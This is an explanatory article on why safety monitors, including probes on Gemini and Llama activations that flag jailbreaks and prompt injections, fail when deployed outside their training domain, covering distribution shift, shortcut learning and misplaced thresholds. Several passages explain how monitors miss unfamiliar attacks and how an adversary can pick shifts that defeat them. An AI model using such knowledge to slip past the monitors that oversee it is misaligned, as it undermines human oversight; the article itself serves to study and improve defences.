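# Why a safety monitor's training data must match the domain where it is deployed

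## What is a safety monitor, and what does it mean for its training data to match its deployment domain?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores the data passing through a system and triggers an alarm, a block or a human review when the score is high. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless" or "fake" and "genuine". *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "safety monitor" for classifiers that read a language model's internal state to catch harmful requests before they lead to unsafe output. The term also fits detectors of cloned voices and generated video.

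Developers train a monitor on one set of data, and operators then run it on another. The two sets are never identical, if only because the second is produced after training. How similar they are, and in what ways, strongly affects how many harmful items the monitor misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

### Three monitors

The South Korean mobile operator LG Uplus offers a monitor that runs on its customers' phones. Its call app, ixi-O, includes a module named Anti-DeepVoice that checks during a call whether a voice is synthetic. The Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'* reports that the module launched on June 30, 2025 after training on 3,000 hours of call data. The monitor also checks what people say for signs of voice phishing, or fraud by phone, according to GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and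 Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade body. One component detects speech, another transcribes it, and a small language model judges from the text whether the call is likely to be phishing. LG Uplus trained that model on records of real crimes from the Korean police and the National Forensic Service. The monitor warns the user during the call with a sound and a pop-up, and the audio stays on the phone.

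YouTube has a monitor that detects AI use in videos. Since 2024 the platform has labelled AI-made content when creators disclose it. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that from May 2026 the company would also apply a label automatically if its systems detect significant photorealistic use of AI and the creator has not specified whether they used any. A creator who disagrees can usually change the label. The company did not specify its technical methods, as The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* pointed out, so outsiders know the monitor's inputs and outputs but little about how it works.

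The third monitor is a probe that Google DeepMind built to detect prompts asking its Gemini language model for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Gemini computes these anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. The task is delicate because an attacker's prompt can look much like a request from someone defending a network, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

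### From input to alarm

Whatever the medium, the path runs from input to score to threshold to action. The probe is the easiest place to see it. Gemini splits a prompt into n tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations x_j for each token at a given layer. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the monitor multiplies each of these vectors by a vector of learned weights w, averages the results over the whole prompt and adds a constant b. A function σ then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

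score = σ( (1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j + b )

If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator can run a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue its answer. Training finds the w and b whose scores best match the labels on the training examples. The threshold is a separate choice, which Kramár and colleagues make on a second set of labelled data.

A monitor can have more than one level of response. The Samsung news site SamMobile (2025) describes a phishing alert on Galaxy phones with two levels, a yellow "Suspicion" and a red "Warning". Kramár and colleagues also study a version of their monitor with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a slower, more expensive language model classifies the rest.

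### Counting the errors

A monitor can make two kinds of error, and a single overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. This table uses invented numbers for 10,000 phone calls, of which 100 contain a cloned voice.

| Invented example | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine voice | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on how common cloned voices are. Accuracy does depend on this, which is why this monitor gets 97.9% of calls right while one that never raised an alarm would get 99%.

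People who use tools of this kind are familiar with false positives. YouTube runs a separate likeness detection service, which searches new uploads for the faces of creators who have signed up and sends them possible fakes to review. The company tells users to expect some clips of their real faces among the results.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold mostly use one of two summary figures. In six more invented calls, three cloned voices score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine voices score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

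The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The six calls make nine pairs of one cloned and one genuine voice. The clone scores higher in eight, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags one of the three genuine voices and misses one of the three clones, so its EER is 33%. Random guessing would give 50%. On real data the two rates may never be exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of averaging them at the threshold where they are closest. In that paper genuine speech gets high scores and fake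 speech gets low ones, so clips are flagged when they score below the threshold instead of above it, but the error rates mean the same thing.

Neither figure shows how a monitor performs in use, because computing an EER involves finding the threshold from the correct labels, but an operator has to set a threshold before the calls come in.

### What a domain is

Each of these figures belongs to a particular dataset, and the wider setting that the dataset represents is called its domain. If X is the input a monitor receives and Y is the correct label, a domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. The source domain (S) supplied the training data, and the target domain (T) is where the monitor has to work. The two match perfectly when P_S(X,Y) = P_T(X,Y). Any difference between them is a distribution shift, which *A unifying view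 on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed calling "dataset shift".

For speech, the domain includes what people talk about and how they speak. The genuine recordings that Kwok and colleagues collected range from storybook readings and news sentences to meetings and celebrity interviews. The domain also includes who is speaking, their accent and language, and the recording device. The meeting speech in that collection comes in two versions, one from headsets and one from a single distant microphone. Clip length is also part of the domain, and may be three seconds or thirty minutes.

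Compression can also change a recording's domain. Phones and platforms shrink audio and video with codecs, which are methods of compressing and restoring a signal that leave traces in it. The test recordings in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a dataset for a public challenge in detecting fake speech, include both real and fake speech that has gone through codecs, some at a narrow bandwidth like that of older telephone lines. The organisers then saved every recording in the same file format at the same sampling rate. Two files can therefore share a format and sampling rate but come from different domains.

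Harmful examples also differ in their generator, the software that made the fake. Kwok and colleagues use more than 150 speech synthesizers and estimate that over a thousand exist. The factors for video are much the same, with scenes and cameras in place of speakers and microphones.

Two further components of a domain are easy to overlook because nobody can see or hear them in any single item. They are the share of harmful cases, P(Y), and the labelling policy, which is the rule that decides what counts as harmful. YouTube exempts animation, colour adjustment, background blur and beauty filters from its disclosure rule (*How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). A dating site might well treat beauty filters more strictly. The two sites would then be different domains even if they hosted exactly the same videos.

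### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of X and Y can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), where the bar means "given". In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not, so P(X) differs and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose LG Uplus's customers start taking more calls on speakerphone in the car. The recordings now contain echo and engine noise, but the correct label for a cloned voice is still "cloned". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) attributes such shifts to faulty sensors, changed surroundings, biased sampling and use outside the intended setting, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

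Label shift is a change in the share of harmful cases, P(Y), while the cases within each class look the same as before, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, a fraud gang might launch a campaign that raises cloned voices from one call in 1,000 to one in 100. The gang uses the same software as earlier fraudsters, so the clones sound the same. But if a faint buzz occurs in some clones and some genuine calls, a call with the buzz is now more likely to be a clone than it was before the campaign. This is why *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, among the things that change under label shift. When the input fully determines the label, P(Y|X) stays fixed and, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes, the same change can count as both label shift and covariate shift.

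In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, LG Uplus might at first want a warning for every synthetic voice, then later exempt people who use a speech synthesizer because they lost their voice to illness. A recording of such a person should trigger a warning before the exemption but not after it. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which all the labels flip overnight while the inputs stay the same. Someone who sees only the inputs cannot detect this change.

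Researchers use these names inconsistently, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012. They themselves call label shift "prior probability shift", and Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class. The choice of definition also affects how to classify the shift caused by a new voice-cloning tool, which changes how cloned speech sounds, P(X|Y), but may not change the share of recordings that are cloned. Moreno-Torres and colleagues first ask whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Because cloning causes the way a cloned recording sounds, their scheme would classify this as concept shift. If concept shift instead means that the correct label of a given recording has changed, the new tool produces covariate shift, because it adds unfamiliar recordings without changing the labels of old ones. The second definition is more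 useful for monitors because it reserves "concept shift" for changes in policy or meaning.

### Partial matches

No working monitor has P_S exactly equal to P_T, but researchers can measure how far apart the two domains are and in which respects. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines two distances. The first measures the shift in X as the least total movement needed to give the source inputs the same distribution as the target inputs. This movement also pairs source inputs with target inputs, and the second distance measures the shift in labelling by comparing the labels within those pairs. A monitor's training data can be close to the deployment domain by one measure and far from it by the other.

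The training and deployment domains can contain the same groups in different proportions, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. For example, speakerphone calls might make up 10% of the training calls but 40% of real calls. The training data would then include every kind of call the monitor will face, but speakerphone calls would be underrepresented.

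The Gemini probe's training data matches its deployment domain only in part, by design. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on short prompts and on conversations of several turns, with attacks and harmless examples of each. They left out long prompts, which take far more compute to train on, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their tests include all of these. They chose the probe's threshold using only short prompts. For conversations of several turns, the weights therefore come from roughly the right kind of data, but the threshold does not. For very long prompts, neither the weights nor the threshold come from the right kind of data.

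Training data can also match deployment better for one class than for the other. If a cloned-voice detector is trained on Korean phone calls and used for Korean customers, its genuine training speech should match theirs well, because the language is the same and the handsets and network are similar. But if a fraudster uses a cloning tool released after training ended, the fake training speech won't match the fraudster's calls.

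Some mismatches are harmless. If callers talk less about the weather and more about football, the acoustic traces of voice cloning do not change, so a detector that relies on them should work as before. But if a detector has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it, even a small change such as a new model of microphone might make it fail.

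## Why does a monitor that tests well fail in another domain?

Developers usually test a monitor on labelled examples held out from its training data. Suppose a cloned-voice detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 held-out calls, an error rate of 2%. If the calls are independent draws from one domain, Hoeffding's inequality puts the detector's true error rate in that domain within 1.4 percentage points of 2%, with 95% confidence. With 100,000 calls, the margin would be 0.4 points.

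The inequality covers only the domain that the test calls came from. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call this a narrow guarantee, because a low test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. More test calls make the error estimate more precise, but only for the old domain. To draw any conclusion about a new domain, a developer has to know how it is related to the old one.

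### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a relation of this kind. It applies to every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all the linear probes that a developer could fit to one layer of Gemini. If ε_S(h) is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the share of target inputs, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S,T) + λ

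The source error, ε_S(h), is what a held-out test estimates.

The divergence, d(S,T), measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers in H can change from source to target. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest difference any pair has between its two fractions. If one pair disagrees on 5% of source calls and 35% of target calls, and no pair has a bigger difference, then ½·d is 0.30. Computing the divergence requires no labels. It ignores any change that the classifiers in H cannot detect, such as a new topic of conversation when every detector in H responds only to acoustic traces of cloning.

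The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If λ is small, some classifier in H does well on both domains, even if the developer hasn't found it, but if λ is large, none does.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to λ. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½·d higher on target inputs than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. When developers estimate the divergence from a finite sample, the full theorem adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

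Suppose a monitor has a source error of 0.02, half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.05. The upper limit on its target error is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37, so a monitor that got 2% of its test items wrong could get as many as 37% wrong in the new domain. The definition of λ also implies a minimum. No classifier in H has a combined source and target error below 0.05, so this monitor's target error must be at least 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, or 3%. A large divergence doesn't prove that the monitor will fail, because the pair of classifiers that produces the divergence may have little to do with the monitor.

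A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the new domain either. Suppose the two video sites that disagree about beauty filters host exactly the same videos, a tenth of which use such filters. The divergence is zero, but every classifier gets each filtered video wrong on one site or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. If it is exactly 0.10, a monitor with a 2% error rate on the first site will have an error rate between 8% and 12% on the second.

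The bound also counts misses and false alarms together, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when harmful items are rare. A developer could prove that a monitor's target error is very low even though the monitor catches no harmful items.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained classifiers mainly on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods and tested them on reviews of clothes. As the theory predicts, error on clothes was higher when the source domain was more distant. But the bound's numerical value was useless here, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They estimated the distance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, which operators can also do as a routine check. They left λ out, reasoning that words of praise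 and complaint mean much the same for any product. Estimating λ would have required many labelled target examples, which a developer could use for training instead.

### How a monitor learns a shortcut

The bound allows a wide range of errors, and shortcut learning is one reason a monitor's error might be near the top of that range. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a simple example of a model that is trained on cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and then classifies any animal on grass as a cow.

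Something similar could happen to a cloned-voice detector. Suppose a developer collects 500 genuine phone calls, nearly all with background noise, and 500 clones, nearly all with a silent background because software generated them. Later, fraudsters play their clones over street noise, and many honest customers call from quiet rooms.

| Invented example | Training calls | Later calls | Result of the rule "silent background means clone" |
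|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, silent background | 490 | 250 | Correct alarm |
| Clone, noisy background | 10 | 250 | Miss |
| Genuine, silent background | 10 | 250 | False alarm |
| Genuine, noisy background | 490 | 250 | Correctly no alarm |

The silence rule gets 98% of the training calls right. Suppose another rule, based on faint traces of speech synthesis, gets 97% right in every row of the table. Nothing in the training objective favours the synthesis rule for having a lasting connection to cloning. Silence is also much easier to detect, so a neural network is likely to learn it first. In practice the network would mix the two rules and give too much weight to silence.

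The held-out test calls come from the same collection as the training calls, with the same 98:2 split, so the silence rule scores 98% and the synthesis rule 97%. A developer who picks the monitor with the higher test score will therefore pick the silence rule, which is right only half the time on the later calls, while the synthesis rule still scores 97%.

The example also illustrates the divergence in the bound. If the errors of the synthesis rule are spread evenly, the two rules disagree on about 5% of the training calls and 50% of the later ones. If H contains both rules, half the divergence is at least the difference between these rates, 0.45.

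The 20 exceptions in the training data are the only evidence against the silence rule. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that in extreme cases such groups are completely missing, and then the training data give no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Researchers often assume that the feature with the lasting connection is the harder one to learn. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes this assumption in its set-up.

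A model can learn to rely on a shortcut even when the right rule is easy to learn and explains every example. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on such tasks. They traced the problem to two ways a shortcut skews the training data, one geometric and the other statistical.

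### Testing on datasets the monitor has never seen

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much held-out tests overestimate the performance of one kind of safety monitor, linear probes that flag malicious prompts. These prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, documents or other material that an AI agent reads. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The harmless prompts include business emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary requests to chatbots.

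Developers usually test on such a collection with five-fold cross-validation. They mix all the prompts, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, developers train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. Researchers already used this kind of test in other fields. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks and merged two near-identical datasets, which left 17 rounds.

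The probe, applied to activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets not used in its training. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC on a conventional held-out test set was 0.997, so that test did not reveal the drop.

Results vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two accuracy figures come from somewhat different samples of prompts.

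| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron | Harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |

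The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The probe's false positive rate rises from 0.8% on the held-out data to 17.4% on these emails. An operator who had seen only the held-out result and used the probe to screen input to an office email assistant would get over 20 times as many false alarms as expected. Mosscap contains only attacks, and the probe misses 20.6% of them, compared with 0.5% of the attacks in the held-out data.

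The names of the attacks don't reliably predict what will transfer. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when Fomin left each out of training. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. With neither AdvBench nor HarmBench in training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had helped the probe catch the other.

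Changing the underlying language model did not remove the gap. On unseen datasets, AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Google's Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two smaller Qwen-3.5 models from Alibaba. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.910, about the same as the version with 8 billion. The probes also missed different attacks depending on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

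### Are shortcuts to blame?

Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source of each prompt from the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though, because five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts still had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points.

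To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin refitted the classifier with each dataset left out in turn, and for feature j computed

r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets )

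A feature that signals an attack in any dataset should keep its weight, with r_j near 1, while one that depends on a particular dataset will lose it. If features with r_j below 0.5 count as shortcuts, they make up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Some of the shortcuts looked like good evidence of an attack. One responded far more often to malicious prompts than to harmless ones, but kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

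If these features caused the gap, removing them should help. On Llama, removing them lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. The experiment shows that probes do much worse on unfamiliar datasets and that they put a lot of weight on dataset-specific features, but a causal link between the two is plausible, not proven.

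Standard remedies did not help much either. Fomin tried seven, and their effect on average accuracy for unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. One was adversarial training, which penalises a model for using information that reveals the dataset. Others gave some datasets or categories more weight. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also have contained something useful for spotting attacks. The effect also varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about safety partly overlap, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

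*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed to work across domains and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing.

Some methods do improve accuracy when the domain changes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy gains over ordinary training of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, two image benchmarks for shortcut learning. It argues that older methods fail because they make inputs from different domains look alike without checking which features they are matching, and so can end up matching the shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that models that rate answers about images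 had learned to judge by the text alone, and raised average accuracy in six unfamiliar settings from 68.1% to 78.5%. In both cases the researchers knew what kind of shortcut they were looking for, which a developer with 18 datasets scraped from different places usually doesn't know.

### A monitor that fell from 0.834 to 0.448

The drop was even larger in a 2026 competition at PAN, a series of public contests in text analysis. Entrants had to judge whether a language model's written reasoning in response to a request was safe or unsafe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes an entry that used XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on many languages. The contest scored entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches. The classifier scored 0.834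 on held-out training data but only 0.448 on the contest's test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test set.

The training texts were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and all in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result can't show how much each one hurt the monitor's performance.

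Every other trained classifier that Condrey reports also scored lower in the test than in validation, and the validation scores poorly predicted which would do best in the test. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.793 in validation, lower than XLM-RoBERTa, but 0.500 in the test, higher than XLM-RoBERTa.

A companion task in the same contest, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, gives a clear example of a shortcut. The training data were all mathematics, and 93.6% of the samples contained the heading "Final Answer:", which Condrey identifies as characteristic of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The heading was one of the best clues available to a classifier trained on those data. It never appeared in the test data, 84% of which covered other subjects such as business and finance. Condrey argues from cases like this that how well a feature predicts the label in training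 matters less than whether it occurs in the new domain at all. He developed this idea after seeing the results and calls it a hypothesis.

Replacing dead features did not fix the classifier. Condrey dropped five of them and added seven measures of vocabulary that occur in any text, which raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

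Models that do better in their own domain often do better in others too. In 2021 Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each in its own domain and in another. On many pairs of domains, the two accuracies, plotted against each other, fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a new set that other researchers had collected in the same way. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. These results suggest that shortcuts are not all that matters, because if they were, the models that do best in their own domain should often do worst in others.

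The line appears when both accuracies are on a probit scale, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that does this, the relation in its simplest form is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

In one of the simulations that Miller and colleagues ran, k was 0.7. A model with 95% accuracy in its original domain would then have 87.5% in the new domain, and a model with 99% would have 94.8%. Both lose accuracy, but the second model is still more accurate than the first. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of training data from the original domain changed the models' accuracy in both domains, but the results stayed on the same line.

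This doesn't contradict the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which gives the worst case for a whole class of classifiers and doesn't describe a typical one. It does mean that a developer choosing between two monitors has some reason to prefer the one with the better held-out score. But a good held-out score doesn't show how large the loss will be. To find k, someone has to test several models on labelled data from the new domain.

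Pretraining on broad data sometimes improves accuracy in a new domain by more than the improvement in the training domain would predict. Miller and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pretrained models were more accurate in both the training domain and the new one. On satellite images, the relationship between the two accuracies was the same for both groups of models. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, the pretrained models showed a different relationship, perhaps because ImageNet had taught them to recognise objects from many angles.

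When Miller and colleagues skipped the final training on the home domain, the performance gap between two sets of small photographs shrank but did not disappear. Some of the gap therefore came from specialising in the home domain, and some from the new photographs being harder for the models of the time.

Condrey provides similar evidence. His best system for spotting AI-written solutions used two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which he had not trained on the contest's data. When both models gave the same answer, the system used it; otherwise it used the answer from a conventional classifier. The system scored 0.85 in the test, compared with 0.69 for the conventional classifier alone.

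The probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* are also built on broadly pretrained language models, yet they lose 8 to 17 points of AUC. Despite the language model's broad training, the probe learns what counts as an attack from about 17 datasets. Held-out scores didn't help in choosing between the four models either. Their cross-validation AUCs were all between 0.996 and 0.999, and the model with the lowest came second on unseen datasets.

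### Where the regularity breaks down

A model's accuracy in one domain does not always predict its accuracy in another. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in images of tissue, using images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. An operator who knew only a model's accuracy on the familiar hospitals could not have predicted how well it would work at the new one.

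*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line is common partly because of how researchers choose their tests. A shortcut does harm only if its connection with the label weakens or reverses in the new domain. Testing the cloned-voice monitor in another city will not expose the silence rule if clones there are also mostly silent and genuine calls mostly noisy. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes a shortcut, and proves that the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading test datasets it examines do not meet these conditions.

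Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that an average can also hide a reversal, in which models that do better in their original domain do worse on part of the new one. For each test they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which examples in the new domain each model got right. They then searched for the largest group of examples on which the models that did better in the original domain did worse. In a set of chest X-rays from a new hospital, accuracy in the original domain had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 images, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000. The subset made up about half the data in a set of online comments that classifiers had to label as toxic or not, a task close to that of many safety monitors, but only 6% in a set of sketches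 of everyday objects.

A search this thorough might find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models that had not been used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the examples that most models got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficult cases alone do not explain the reversal. In the X-rays, the models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining.

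Testing in one other domain is therefore not enough to show that a monitor will transfer. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on several unfamiliar test sets, controlling for in-domain accuracy. Results on different test sets were sometimes positively correlated and sometimes negatively, and the pattern varied from model to model. Leave-one-dataset-out testing reduces this problem by using many datasets, but Fomin warns that it will understate the loss in performance if the datasets were built in similar ways, because they may share a shortcut that leaving one out won't reveal. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy in a new domain without labels also have difficulty with datasets that contain strong shortcuts.

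Safety monitors also receive inputs from people who want them to fail. Miller and colleagues' explanation of the line assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier. They treat each input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the shift as a push in a random direction. A random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the push barely affects the result. If an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction instead, the line can disappear, and two models with the same accuracy in the training domain can have very different accuracies under attack. For example, a fraudster who notices that calls with street noise never trigger a warning will add street noise to every call.

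## Why does a threshold set in one domain give the wrong alarms in another?

Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold from scores in the original domain. If the scores shift in a new domain, that threshold can give the wrong alarms even though the monitor still separates harmful items from harmless ones.

In the six invented calls used earlier to explain the AUC, the cloned voices scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the genuine ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a new phone network compresses the audio differently, which halves every score. The clones now score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, and the genuine voices 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. A clone still scores above a genuine voice in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is still 0.89, and the EER is still 33%. But at the old threshold of 0.5, the monitor now catches none of the three clones, where it used to catch two. A threshold of 0.25 would restore the old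 results.

If the new network had instead mixed up the order of the scores, no threshold would help. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the first failure "threshold shift" and the second "ranking collapse".

Zhou and Wang (2026) proved in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that AUC and EER can't reveal a threshold shift caused by any change that keeps the scores in the same order. The items above a given threshold on the new scores are exactly those above some threshold on the old ones. The same trade-offs between misses and false alarms are therefore available, and AUC and EER depend only on those trade-offs.

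One example is SSL-AASIST, a detector of fake speech. Its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally likely, was 0.21% on recordings from its home dataset. On In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 real and fake recordings, its EER was 11.2%, which suggests it was worse there but still usable. With the threshold set on its home dataset, however, it flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild as fake and missed only 0.3% of the fakes. The detector had also become worse at scoring fake speech differently from genuine speech, but most of the false alarms came from the threshold. A threshold better suited to In-the-Wild would have reduced the false alarm rate to 11.2%, though the detector would then have missed 11.2% of the fakes.

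The two failures can also occur together. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a request about an image is safe, and set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. When they moved probes from a benchmark called MSSBench to one called VSCBench, the rate rose to between 55% and 80%. It stayed below 14% when they moved probes from VSCBench to MSSBench. Resetting the thresholds using harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful requests on average, compared with 30% to 41% for probes trained on the same benchmark and tested on new images. The transferred probes had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, so no threshold could have separated harmful requests from harmless ones well.

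### High AUC, few attacks caught

Another weakness of AUC is that it covers every possible threshold, including those with far more false alarms than an operator would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines what this hides in detectors that use a language model's internal computations to find jailbreaks. One of these, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.

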